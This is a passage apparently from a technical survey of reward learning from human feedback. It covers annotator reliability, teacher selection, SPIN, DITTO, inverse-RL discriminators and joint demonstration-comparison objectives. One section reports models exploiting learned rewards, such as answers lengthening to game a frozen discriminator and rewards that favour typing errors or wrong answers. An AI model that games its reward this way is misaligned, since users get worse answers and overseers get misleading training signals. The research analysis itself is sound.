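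This works because the reward links the three questions. If the questions are unrelated, two teachers aren't enough. Suppose Ann is right with probability a and Bo with probability b, and their errors are independent. Their rate of agreement then satisfies

2 · agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

If they agree on 74% of questions, the right-hand side is 0.48. Ann could be right 90% of the time and Bo 80%, or the other way round. With a third teacher, Cy, who agrees with Ann on 66% of questions and with Bo on 62%, there are three equations for three unknowns. They give (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so Ann is right 90% of the time, Bo 80% and Cy 70%. (Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit equally well, so the learner must also assume that people do better than chance.)

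*PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models, traces models of this kind to work by Dawid and Skene in 1979. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to comparisons of language-model responses. Each annotator gets a 3-by-3 table of the probability that they give each label (worse, equal or better) for each possible true preference. The method alternates between estimating the true preferences and re-estimating the tables, then uses the estimated reliabilities to weight each training example. A table can capture patterns that a single β can't, such as a tendency to say "equal" too often whichever response is better.

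### When most teachers share a mistake

Now suppose Ann and Bo both wrongly believe that the fast corridor is full of building work. The corridor comes up in 30 of 100 questions. Ann and Bo get those 30 wrong and the rest right, while Cy gets all 100 right. Ann and Bo always agree, and each agrees with Cy 70% of the time. The same equations then give an estimated accuracy of 100% for Ann and Bo and 70% for Cy.

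No other calculation could do better, because the 300 answers would be the same if Cy were the misinformed one. Asking the same people more questions wouldn't help either. The learner needs evidence from outside the group, such as a measurement of how long the corridor takes, or an extra assumption about who knows what.

Estimating reliability separately for each subject makes this worse. Because all of Cy's disagreements concern the fast corridor, the learner would set Cy's β for that subject to 0. With an annotator table for that subject, the learner would even treat Cy's answers as their opposites.

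### Reliability by subject

It still makes sense to let β vary by subject, since a cleaner may judge clearance well and speed badly, and a dispatcher the reverse. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) replaces each teacher's single β with a function β(ξ₁, ξ₂) of the two trajectories being compared. In its simulation, each of four artificial teachers has a centre of expertise, and β falls with distance from it. Some comparisons therefore lie outside every teacher's expertise, typically when the two trajectories come from different areas.

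They trained agents on two simulated control tasks with PEBBLE, an established method for learning from comparisons. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the final reward over five runs.

| How the learner chose teacher and question | Balancing a pole on a cart | Two-legged walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher, pairs that the reward models disagree about | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
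| Most expert teacher, same kind of pairs | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert teacher, similar pairs | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert teacher, mixture of both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the expert teacher made a large difference on the walking task. The pole results vary so much between runs that five runs are too few to conclude much about the smaller gaps. Daniels-Koch and Freedman paired similar clips to keep each question within one teacher's expertise. The two clips may then be too alike for the learner to gain much from comparing them, which could explain the lower score on the pole task.

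The learner in this test knew every teacher's β for every question, so the results show how much a learner could gain from knowing exactly how reliable each teacher is. Learning β from the teachers' answers is harder. If Ann splits 60:40 on questions about noise, she may judge noise badly, or she may judge it well and find that it matters little. Having a second teacher answer the same questions shows which of the two is more reliable about noise, but not how much noise matters, because comparisons can't separate β from the scale of the reward. *PEBS* and other partial-pooling methods limit a related problem, too few labels per person, by pulling each rater's estimates towards the group average.

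*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) models β as a function of context and alternates between fitting β and fitting the reward. It also derives confidence bounds for the reward, so a system choosing among several responses can pick the one with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate. This guards against choosing responses that score well only because unreliable annotators judged them.

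### Whom to ask

A less reliable teacher can sometimes give a more informative answer. Suppose the learner already knows that the wide route beats the fast one, and wants to know whether the gap is 0.1 or 1. A reliable teacher with β = 50 picks the wide route more than 99% of the time in both cases, so the answer provides only 0.003 bits of information. A noisier teacher with β = 2 picks it 55% of the time if the gap is small and 88% if it's large, so the answer provides 0.10 bits. If the learner didn't know which route was better, and the gap could be +1 or −1, the reliable teacher's answer would provide 1 bit and the noisier teacher's 0.47.

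Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, turn this into an algorithm:

1. Draw two items at random.
2. For each teacher, compute how accurate the learner's belief should be, on average, after that teacher's answer.
3. Ask the teacher with the best result and update the belief.

In a test on restaurant recommendations, the reward had three weights (cleanliness, spiciness and whether the place is vegan-friendly), and 21 simulated teachers had rationality values (β) spread evenly from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, averaged across 100 random rewards, the algorithm had a lower error than always asking the most rational teacher, asking teachers at random, or always asking one with β = 1. It started with the most rational teachers while it was learning which features people liked, then moved to less rational ones to learn how much people liked them.

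The advantage depends on the learner knowing every β exactly and on people's mistakes following the exponential formula, because the learner infers the size of the gap entirely from how often people err. The questions were also random. A learner that could choose its questions would probably get much of the same information from a reliable teacher by picking closer comparisons.

Freedman and colleagues study a problem, the hidden utility bandit, in which the agent must pay to consult a teacher. On each of 1,000 turns, it either takes an action, which earns a reward it can't see, or pays to ask a teacher to compare two outcomes. Their algorithm, Active Teacher Selection (ATS), keeps a belief about the hidden rewards and simulates possible futures to decide whether to act or ask, and whom to ask. In one test, the agent recommends AI conferences to a student, and three professors with β values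 of 0, 0.01 and 50 judge which types of paper are relevant. Across 20 such problems, ATS earned more than methods that gather feedback only for a fixed initial period. It also did much better when it could choose the professor than when it got a random one.

The fixed-period methods were at a disadvantage, however, because they could ask only the professor with β = 0.01. In the paper's example, that professor picks the better type of paper 52% of the time even when the gap in relevance is widest. Freedman and colleagues correctly observe that this professor can still be more informative than the one with β = 50 when the agent needs to know whether a paper type scores 8 or 6 and is comparing it with a type that scores 5. But the professor's choices differ by half a percentage point between the two cases, so telling them apart would take about 40,000 answers.

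A second experiment uses medical tests as the teachers. Symptom surveys, antigen tests and laboratory tests differ in price and accuracy, and the agent has to find the better of two simulated COVID-19 vaccines. ATS identified the better vaccine with few tests. Giving out vaccines at random earned slightly more reward because it involved no testing costs, but it did not show which vaccine was better.

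Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate relative β values. If several teachers repeatedly compare the same pair, and the learner knows which item is better, each teacher's β is proportional to the logarithm of their odds of picking the better item. Someone right 90% of the time has about 1.6 times the β of someone right 80% of the time (ln 9 / ln 4). In simulations with true β values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25, which is small enough to tell an expert from a guesser but too large to rank teachers of similar skill.

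### Demonstrators of unknown skill

Demonstrations raise the same problem with less overlap, because two people rarely pass through exactly the same states. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, learn a policy rather than a reward, and estimate each person's skill along the way. Their method, ILEED, gives every demonstrator a list of skills and every state a list of the skills it calls for. Multiplying and adding the two lists, then squeezing the total to between 0 and 1, gives that person's expertise ρ in that state. With a limited set of actions, the model of the person is

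P(action) = ρ · (best policy's probability of the action) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions)

The learner adjusts the policy and both sets of lists together until the recorded actions are as probable as possible.

One test used a grid world with moving obstacles and ten simulated demonstrators, of whom one was competent and the rest acted almost at random. ILEED scored 0.91 out of 1, and plain copying scored 0.18. When all ten were equally competent, ILEED scored 0.94 and plain copying 0.63, so some of ILEED's lead comes from filtering out random actions and not from telling demonstrators apart. When six people of varying skill steered a robot arm, ILEED's success rate averaged 66.4% over seven selections of the data, against 61.6% for the best competing method, but the two tied when they used everyone's demonstrations.

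Letting skill vary by state made no difference in most of the tests. It mattered when three simulated demonstrators were each expert in one of three tasks and almost random in the others. In that case, ILEED scored 0.70 by combining their strengths, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44. When the demonstrators acted well at least half the time outside their own task, the best of them did better than ILEED.

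The method can also get the policy itself wrong. If someone takes the middle route 60% of the time and each of the others 20%, they may be an expert whose best policy is that mixture, or someone with ρ = 0.4 whose best policy is always the middle route. Adding a second person who takes the middle route 40% of the time doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because they have a quarter of the first person's expertise under either reading. Beliaev and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the ambiguity disappears when the same skills govern several states and the learner knows which skills each state calls for.

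### Unskilled, misinformed or simply different

Every method above assumes that the teachers want the same thing. Suppose nine people in the building prefer the fast route, and a tenth, Dee, uses a wheelchair and needs the robot to keep clear. She picks the wide route in 18 of 20 comparisons. A learner that fits one shared reward concludes that the reward is speed. The β that best explains Dee's answers is then 0, so they have no effect on the learned reward. That would be correct if Dee were guessing, but here the learner ignores the person whom the robot's behaviour affects most.

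Dee's answers are about 1,600 times as probable under "clearance" with β = 2.2 as under pure guessing, which is evidence that she isn't just guessing. A learner should therefore compare "this person is noisy" with "this person has a different reward" before it lowers anyone's weight. That comparison can't distinguish Dee from someone who is consistently misinformed, so the designer needs other data.

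| Evidence to collect | Careless | Misinformed | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question later, reworded or with the options swapped | Answers change | Answers stay | Answers stay |
| Questions with a checkable answer, such as which route is quicker | Scattered errors | Errors on one subject | Few errors |
| Questions to answer as if only speed mattered | Scattered errors | Errors on one subject | Few errors |
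| The original question, after showing them the relevant facts | No pattern | Answers change | Answers stay |

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes collecting the evidence in the top row. Its method scores each annotator on how consistent they are over time, under different framings and in different orders, then multiplies their contribution to the training loss by that score. Dee keeps full weight under this method, but would lose weight if the score measured agreement with other annotators. An annotator who is confidently wrong also keeps full weight.

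Whether disagreement counts as error also depends on the question. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Checking annotators against one another suits the first role, and the second if the fact is objective. It doesn't suit learning what a community thinks or letting a representative group decide, because disagreement is then part of the answer. Coyne recommends splitting a labelling task into parts and handling each according to its role. In the robot's building, the learner could estimate teachers' reliability on which route is quicker, without reducing anyone's weight on how close is too close.

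Projects differ on whether to select teachers by their agreement with the developers. According to Coyne, OpenAI openly trained InstructGPT in 2022 towards its developers' own preferences, and used 75% agreement with their labels as a soft cut-off when selecting annotators. Anthropic's researchers did not filter by agreement that year, though they banned a few people who gave very poor data. The cut-off suits InstructGPT's stated aim, but the result can't then be taken to represent the public. Freedman and colleagues warn that a similar effect can occur without a deliberate filter. If β estimates are biased against some group, a learner that chooses its teachers will ask that group less often.

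If a learner models teachers as having different values, it has to keep several rewards. Someone then has to decide what the robot should maximize, and more data about the teachers' reliability can't settle that. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, lists as options an average reward, a reward for each subgroup, a reward for each person, or a compromise that is robust across people.

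### Inferring a person's type from a few answers

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on comparisons from many types of people, where each type shares one reward. Given a few answers from a new person, the network predicts that person's next choice without retraining.

In simulation, a small transformer predicted 94% of choices correctly for new people drawn from the same population as its training data, but only 78% for people whose rewards came from outside that population. Sun and colleagues proved that a single layer applying one fixed linear map to a summary of a person's answers cannot adapt to such people from choices alone. They call this adaptation "fundamentally impossible" even for expressive networks, but their proof does not cover those. Skalse and colleagues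 proved that noisy comparisons determine the reward when the response model is right, so the choices still contain the information needed to adapt.

Their remedy is to record how long people take. In a standard model of decision-making, evidence drifts towards one option at a speed set by the reward gap, and the person answers when it reaches a boundary. Writing a choice as +1 or −1, the model implies

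reward gap = ½ · (average choice) / (average response time)

When the gap shrinks from 2 to 0.2, the average choice falls from 0.76 to 0.10 and the average time rises from 0.19 to 0.25, so close calls take longer. With response times, accuracy rose from 78% to 89% for unfamiliar people but fell from 94% to 88% for familiar ones. When 42 people made real choices between snacks, accuracy for unfamiliar people rose from 63% to 71% with 16 example answers.

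Response times might also help to separate carelessness from weak preference. Both produce answers near 50:50, but people who are rushing respond quickly, while people who find the options equally good take longer. Sun and colleagues' model can't use this difference because it treats each person's caution as part of the scale of their reward. The averages also require several people of the same type to answer the same question, which ordinary labelling projects would have to arrange.

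### Labels from AI systems

A learner can treat a language model that judges responses as one more teacher with its own β. It is cheap, and Coyne cites early studies in which training on AI labels did about as well as, or better than, training on human labels on benchmarks. But AI judges share errors, which is why the ten judges were worth only about 3.5 independent ones. If nine of them and one person label the same responses, a method based on agreement may rate the person as the unreliable one. It is safer to estimate the AI's reliability only by comparing it with people, on a sample that both have labelled.

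Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer of two answers in 72% of 10,000 pairs. On a separate 500 pairs that people also judged, the AI prefers the longer answer 70% of the time and people 58%. A standard correction from survey statistics subtracts this 12-point difference from the 72%, giving an estimate of 60% for people's preference over the whole set. The 500 human labels alone would give 58%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. If the AI and the people disagree on 15% of the shared pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points. If they disagree on 30%, its standard error is 2.4 points, which is worse than using the human labels alone.

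## Can a human-written answer be treated as better than a language model's own samples?

Comparisons can also be made without a judge, which costs even less than using an AI judge. The learner takes a prompt that a person has already answered, has the language model answer it too, and records the person's answer as the winner. Ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations only raises the probability of the person's answer, while training on the pair also lowers the probability of the model's own answer. Because the model can answer each prompt many times, a few demonstrations can produce thousands of comparisons.

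Ibarz and colleagues labelled clips of human Atari play as better than the agent's own clips, and Metz and colleagues ranked expert segments above random behaviour in simulation. An expert nearly always does better than random behaviour, but a language model's answer may be as good as the person's, and nobody checks whether the label is correct.

### Training on pairs without a reward model

Most of these methods use direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. RLHF usually maximizes the reward minus α times the KL divergence, which here measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model. For a reward r, the best model under that objective is

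π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / α) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the response and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = α · log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + α · log Z(x)

So every model has an implied reward, which is high for responses that it makes more likely than the reference model does. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels, and the loss for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ is

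−log F(α · log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − α · log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

with F the logistic function. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If α = 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22.

### SPIN and its ceiling

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, built a repeated procedure on this loss, called SPIN. Each round has three steps:

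1. The model answers the prompts in a set of demonstrations.
2. A copy of the model trains on the pairs, with the demonstration as y⁺, the model's answer as y⁻, and the model from the start of the round as the reference.
3. The trained copy replaces the model.

Chen and colleagues prove that if the copy reaches the exact minimum of the loss, then

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) · [q(y | x) / π_old(y | x)]^(1/α)

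where q is the probability that the demonstrators write y. Responses that demonstrators write more often than the model does become more likely.

Suppose demonstrators give a short answer 60% of the time and a long one 40% of the time, and the model starts out giving the short one 20% of the time. With α = 2, the model's share of short answers rises to 38%, then 49%, then 55%, and approaches 60%. Even if every reader preferred the long answers, the model would learn to write more short ones, because training uses no information about what readers like.

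When the model matches the demonstrators, any response is equally likely to be the winner or the loser of a pair, and no change to the model lowers the average loss, so training stops. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation because a fixed set of human answers caps the model's performance.

The formula also shows that the model may not settle at the ceiling. With α = 0.4, the share of short answers in the example would jump from 20% to 96% and then fall to 3%, with larger swings each round. Chen and colleagues recommend a larger α as the model gets close to the demonstrations.

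Four rounds of SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six public benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, with smaller gains each round. The model had already been fine-tuned on UltraChat, a dialogue dataset, and SPIN reused 50,000 prompts from it. Further ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat added less than one point. From the second round on, the SPIN model also beat one trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4.

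But OpenAI's Turbo models, not people, wrote the dialogues in UltraChat, so in this experiment a small model learned from a stronger one. The label "the demonstration is better" was probably right most of the time, but that is little evidence of how often it would be right if people wrote the demonstrations.

### DITTO and one person's writing

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, used demonstrations to teach a model to write like one particular person. Their method, DITTO, needs fewer than ten examples. It first fine-tunes the model briefly on them, then repeatedly samples new answers and trains with DPO on a ranking:

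demonstrations > latest version of the model > earlier versions > the version it started from

In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with a sample from the latest version of the model, 20% compare a demonstration with a sample from an earlier version, and 10% compare a later version's sample with an earlier version's. The reference model stays fixed throughout.

In the main test, a 7-billion-parameter model learned from seven texts by each of 20 authors. GPT-4 then picked which of two generated texts sounded more like a real text by the author. Shaikh and colleagues also had 16 people write four example emails each and then choose blind between emails from the different methods. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons each method won.

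| Method | Emails and blogs (GPT-4 judging) | News articles (GPT-4 judging) | Emails (participants judging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 | 68.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the examples | 56.8 | 73.9 | 55.5 |
| SPIN | 51.6 | 62.1 | – |
| GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant refined | – | – | 46.9 |
| GPT-4 with the task alone | 31.9 | 19.4 | 27.3 |

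The participants' verdicts are better evidence than the GPT-4 judge's scores, because the judge scored only likeness to the author, not quality. Many participants were PhD students who knew how to prompt a language model, so the prompting baselines were reasonably strong for 2024. But participants could start from a GPT-4 draft and often changed nearly half of it, so some of the "human" examples were partly GPT-4's writing.

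A separate test removed parts of DITTO one at a time. The full method won 70.1% of its contests. Resetting the reference model every round, as SPIN does, lowered that to 45.8%, and sampling the model's answers only once, at the start, lowered it to 57.3%. Dropping the comparisons between versions of the model lowered it by only two points. Those comparisons assume that each version is better than the last, but in these tests the second round was slightly worse than the first.

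One of the researchers also gave four demonstrations and 500 comparisons for the same writing tasks. The 500 comparisons between the original model's answers didn't help, because none of those answers were close to what the person wanted. Comparisons did help when the answers came from a model already trained on the demonstrations, but 500 weren't enough to match DITTO. This is one person's data, so the exact ratio of comparisons to demonstrations means little.

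Shaikh and colleagues say that DITTO, unlike plain fine-tuning, can outperform the demonstrator. Their lemma guarantees this if

J(π*) − (average reward of the demonstrations) > α · KL(π̂ ‖ π*) − α · KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref)

where J is the reward minus the KL penalty, π* is the model that maximizes J and π̂ is the model DITTO produces. By the definition of J, the average reward of π̂ equals J(π*) − α · KL(π̂ ‖ π*) + α · KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref), so the condition is a rearranged version of the conclusion. The paper also justifies its ranking by assuming that the demonstrator earns the highest possible reward, and nobody can outperform such a demonstrator. The ranking of later versions above earlier ones might still push a model past a mediocre writer, but the lemma doesn't show that it will.

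### An explicit reward from demonstrations alone

SPIN and DITTO leave the reward implicit in the model. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, train a separate reward model, using only demonstrations. (Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, add human comparisons.) They look for the reward whose best model, under the same KL penalty, would be most likely to write the demonstrations. The gradient for the reward's parameters θ is

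(average of ∇r over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇r over the model's own answers)

The learner trains the reward model on pairs in which the demonstration is preferred to the language model's own answer. This raises the reward of demonstrations and lowers the reward of the model's current answers. The learner then trains the language model to maximize that reward, and repeats both steps with new answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a game between the reward and the model, much like adversarial imitation learning. The gradient is zero when the distribution of the model's answers matches that of the demonstrations, so learning an explicit reward has the same ceiling as SPIN.

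The method adds a scorer that works on any answer. Zeng and colleagues trained one on UltraChat and tested it on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer. After two rounds, its average accuracy was 69.8%, up from 55.9% at the start, with large gains on chat and reasoning. On safety questions, accuracy fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, about the same as random guessing. The language model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 5.37 to 6.60 out of 10.

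In the same tests, SPIN reached 6.16 after one round, then fell to 3.29 after two. Chen and colleagues had reported steady gains over four rounds from a slightly different starting model. Overshooting could cause such a drop, though Zeng and colleagues didn't test for it. SPIN seems at least to be sensitive to its settings.

In another experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model learned to summarize posts, again from demonstrations written by a stronger model, which had 6.9 billion parameters. The smaller model's win rate against the stronger one rose from 24% to 33%.

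### What the label teaches

A reward model trained to prefer demonstrations over a language model's samples learns how much more often demonstrators write a response than the language model does. If it trains perfectly, the reward is log[q(y | x) / π(y | x)] plus a constant, where q is the demonstrators' distribution and π is the language model's.

Suppose people answer a set of factual questions correctly 80% of the time and the model 90% of the time. People also leave a typing error in 30% of their answers, and the model in 1%. If correctness and typing errors are unrelated, the reward has a separate part for each.

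| Feature of the answer | People | Model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 90% | −0.12 |
| Wrong | 20% | 10% | +0.69 |
| Contains a typing error | 30% | 1% | +3.40 |
| No typing error | 70% | 99% | −0.35 |

The reward is highest for wrong answers with typing errors. If the model were worse than people at the questions, the reward would favor correct answers, but it would still depend more on typing errors than on correctness because typing errors identify the author more reliably.

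*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) found this problem with length. The researchers applied adversarial imitation learning to a 3-billion-parameter model, using a discriminator whose only inputs were eight named features, including length and another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. When they trained the discriminator once and then froze it, the model's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator usually rated the model's answers as more expert than the demonstrations.

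Retraining the discriminator on the model's latest answers kept answers near 648 tokens long. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, the model trained this way won 85.8% of decided comparisons against the original model, while the model trained with a frozen discriminator won 58.1%. When length was not among the features, the two models did about equally well.

The same paper tested DPO with demonstrations as winners and the model's saved answers as losers. DPO applied directly to the original model had a 46.9% win rate against it, no better than chance. When DPO followed ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations, the win rate was 82.0%, but fine-tuning alone had already reached 79.0%. A model can lower the DPO loss by making its old answers less likely, which probably explains why training on these pairs helped so little when the demonstrations and the model's answers were very different.

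Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, tested the label on human-written text. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. Giving the discriminator short descriptions of plot, style and tone worked better.

The bug-fixing experiment shows the difference between style and quality most clearly. The demonstrations were programmers' own fixes, which usually change very little code. A model trained only on the discriminator's reward learned to make small edits but didn't fix more bugs. A reader can see the size of an edit directly but has to understand the program to know whether the fix is right.

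A more capable discriminator might also notice whether an answer is correct. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains both the model and its critic to reason before they answer, and learns from expert answers without any automatic check. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) rewards the model only with a separate judge's estimate that an answer is a reference answer, and reports that stronger judges learn better reward signals. This challenges the pessimistic reading of the bug-fixing result. But a better judge would also be better at detecting that the model is more accurate than the people, and in the example above it would then reward mistakes.

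It is also hard to tell from the training signals whether the method is working. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the learned reward can rise and the discriminator's accuracy can fall towards 50% without the model answering more questions correctly.

### Do readers prefer the human answer?

The best test would have readers compare a person's answer with a current model's without knowing which is which, but none of these studies did that. Their choice of demonstrations is still informative, because researchers who wanted high-quality answers often got them from a model.

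| Work | Who wrote the demonstrations | Size of the trained model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | OpenAI's Turbo models | 7 billion |
| Shaikh and colleagues | 20 authors; 16 participants, often editing GPT-4 drafts | 7 billion |
| Zeng and colleagues | A 6.9-billion-parameter model; OpenAI's Turbo models | 1 billion and 7 billion |
| Wiliński and colleagues | GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 to 4 billion |
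| Damani and colleagues | Programmers and Reddit writers; o4-mini for an arithmetic task | 3 to 8 billion |

The story experiment by Damani and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. It used Reddit stories that other users had rated highly as demonstrations, and GPT-5.5 compared them with stories by an 8-billion-parameter model. The model won 2% of the comparisons at first and 22% after training with a reward that combined a judge's verdict and the discriminator. If GPT-5.5's judgments are right, the label "human is better" became less accurate as the model improved, falling from 98% correct to 78%. GPT-5.5's taste may not match readers', though. The label could start well below 78% correct when a strong model is compared with a hurried annotator, but that's a guess.

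The answers people prefer can also differ from the answers they typically write. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) trained models on one pool of human-written responses, either weighting them equally or giving more weight to the ones people preferred. Weighting by preference moved the model away from how people write overall, even though people wrote every response. SPIN trains a model to match typical human answers, so it would undo some of the effect of preference training.

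### Filtering, confirming and personal style

One remedy is to keep only good demonstrations, as Damani and colleagues did with their stories. In the factual example, removing people's wrong answers would give correct answers a positive reward. Typing errors would still get a reward of 3.40 unless the filter removed those too. Filtering also requires recognizing good answers, and a team that can do that reliably could score the model's answers as well.

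A learner could instead keep only the pairs in which a judge confirms that the person's answer is better. In the example, only the person is right in 8% of pairs, only the model is right in 18%, and both or neither are right in the other 74%. The filter would therefore keep only 8% of the data, and that share shrinks as the model improves. It would also discard the 18%, which the learner could use by reversing the labels. Reversing them would turn the method into ordinary comparison with an AI judge, including the judge's biases.

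Damani and colleagues use a related check. The reward is the discriminator's score if the answer passes an automatic test and zero if it fails, so a wrong answer can't earn reward by sounding human. On bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as the programmers' own. This works well where a test exists, but most writing has no such test.

Another approach is to compare only answers written by language models, which leaves the discriminator fewer signs of authorship to detect. According to Wiliński and colleagues, a 2024 method called Inverse-RLignment first fine-tunes the model on the demonstrations, then trains the discriminator to separate the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. However, this also treats the fine-tuned model's flaws as good.

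Treating a human-written answer as better than the model's own samples is safest when the goal is personal style. If someone wants emails that sound like their own, an email they wrote is a better example than anything a generic model produces, even if the model's version is more polished. Shaikh and colleagues' study supports this, since participants chose DITTO's emails over GPT-4's.

But a model trained on a few emails can lose other abilities. DITTO's models sometimes refused to write programs, so Shaikh and colleagues route such requests back to the original model. People may also want an assistant that writes a little better than they do, much as Basu and colleagues' passengers wanted a car that drove more cautiously than they did. A few blind comparisons between a person's own emails and the model's would show whether that person prefers the model's.

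## How do language-model methods mix demonstrations, ratings and comparisons?

Most language-model training keeps the feedback types apart by giving each one its own stage. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* sets out the usual sequence:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on demonstrations, which raises the probability of each written answer.
2. A separate reward model trains on comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss −log F(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).
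3. In reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model trains to earn more of the learned reward, minus α times its KL divergence from the model that came out of the first stage.

The same tutorial gives two reasons for using both kinds of data. Demonstrations usually cost more to collect than comparisons, and models trained only on demonstrations do worse, partly because training with a reward model can produce better answers than any in the demonstrations. The order can vary. DeepSeek-R1's developers began training their reasoning model on problems whose answers a program could check. They used demonstrations and comparisons in later stages because a version trained only on automatic checks had mixed several languages in its answers.

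In the usual sequence, the reward model learns nothing from the demonstrations, which influence the final model only through its starting point and the KL penalty. If the demonstrations cover legal questions and cooking but the comparisons cover only cooking, the reward model has no direct evidence about legal answers. Only the KL penalty then stops reinforcement learning from changing those answers in whatever way raises the learned reward. *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) objects that this sequence wastes data and that the reward model ends up scoring answers unlike the ones it trained on.

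### One reward for both datasets

Their remedy, which Li and colleagues call Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), is to fit one reward to both datasets. A comparison already has a likelihood under a reward. For a demonstration, the method uses π_r, the best model for a reward r under the KL penalty, which comes from the same formula as DPO. The learner then looks for the reward that maximizes

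λ_D · E[log π_r(y | x)] + λ_C · E[log F(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

The first average runs over demonstrations and the second over comparisons. The designer chooses λ_D and λ_C.

To see what each demonstration teaches, write log π_r as log π_ref + r/α − log Z, where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first term doesn't depend on the reward, and the gradient of log Z is the average of ∇r/α over the answers that π_r would write. A demonstration y therefore contributes

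(1/α) · [∇r(x, y) − average of ∇r over the answers of π_r]

and a comparison contributes

[1 − F(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))] · [∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻)]

Comparisons and demonstrations both raise the reward of one answer and lower the reward of others. The gradient from a comparison shrinks as the reward model learns to predict the comparison, from 0.5 when the two rewards are equal to 0.12 when the preferred answer's reward is higher by 2. The gradient from the demonstrations shrinks only as the language model's answers come to match the demonstrators'.

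The learner can't compute the average over all of a language model's possible answers, so it alternates between training the reward model and training the language model, as Zeng and colleagues did with demonstrations alone. The only difference is that the reward model also trains on the human comparisons. When λ_D is 0, this reduces to the usual sequence.

Regularized Preference Optimization, a variant that needs less computation, drops the reward model and adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss to the DPO loss. An example in the tutorial suggests why the demonstration term helps, though the tutorial doesn't make this point. Suppose a reference model gives two answers 50% each and never writes a third, and people prefer the first to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum as soon as the second answer has probability 0, even if most of the probability has gone to the third, which nobody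 has judged. If the first answer is also a demonstration, the fine-tuning term prevents this, because it is lowest when the first answer gets all the probability.

### When demonstrators and readers disagree

The joint objective also changes how much the demonstrations count. Suppose a question has a short answer and a long one. Demonstrators write the long answer 40% of the time, but readers prefer it in 73% of comparisons. Let α = 1.

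| Method | Share of long answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations alone | 40% |
| The usual three stages | 64% |
| Joint reward, with the fine-tuned model as reference | 52% |
| Joint reward, with a reference that gives each answer 50% | 57% |

In the usual sequence, the comparisons give the long answer a reward lead of 1, which multiplies its odds by e. In the third row, where λ_D and λ_C are equal, the lead is only 0.47 because the demonstrations count twice, once in the reference model and once in the reward. The reference model already matches the demonstrators, so any lead moves the trained model away from them, and the demonstration term reduces that lead.

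Whether 52% is better than 64% depends on why the demonstrators were brief. The joint reward may have learned a habit that only saved them typing, or, if they were brief because they knew that most people stop reading, something useful that the comparisons missed. The objective doesn't distinguish these cases, and λ_D and λ_C have the same weakness as other weights set by hand.

### What the joint experiments found

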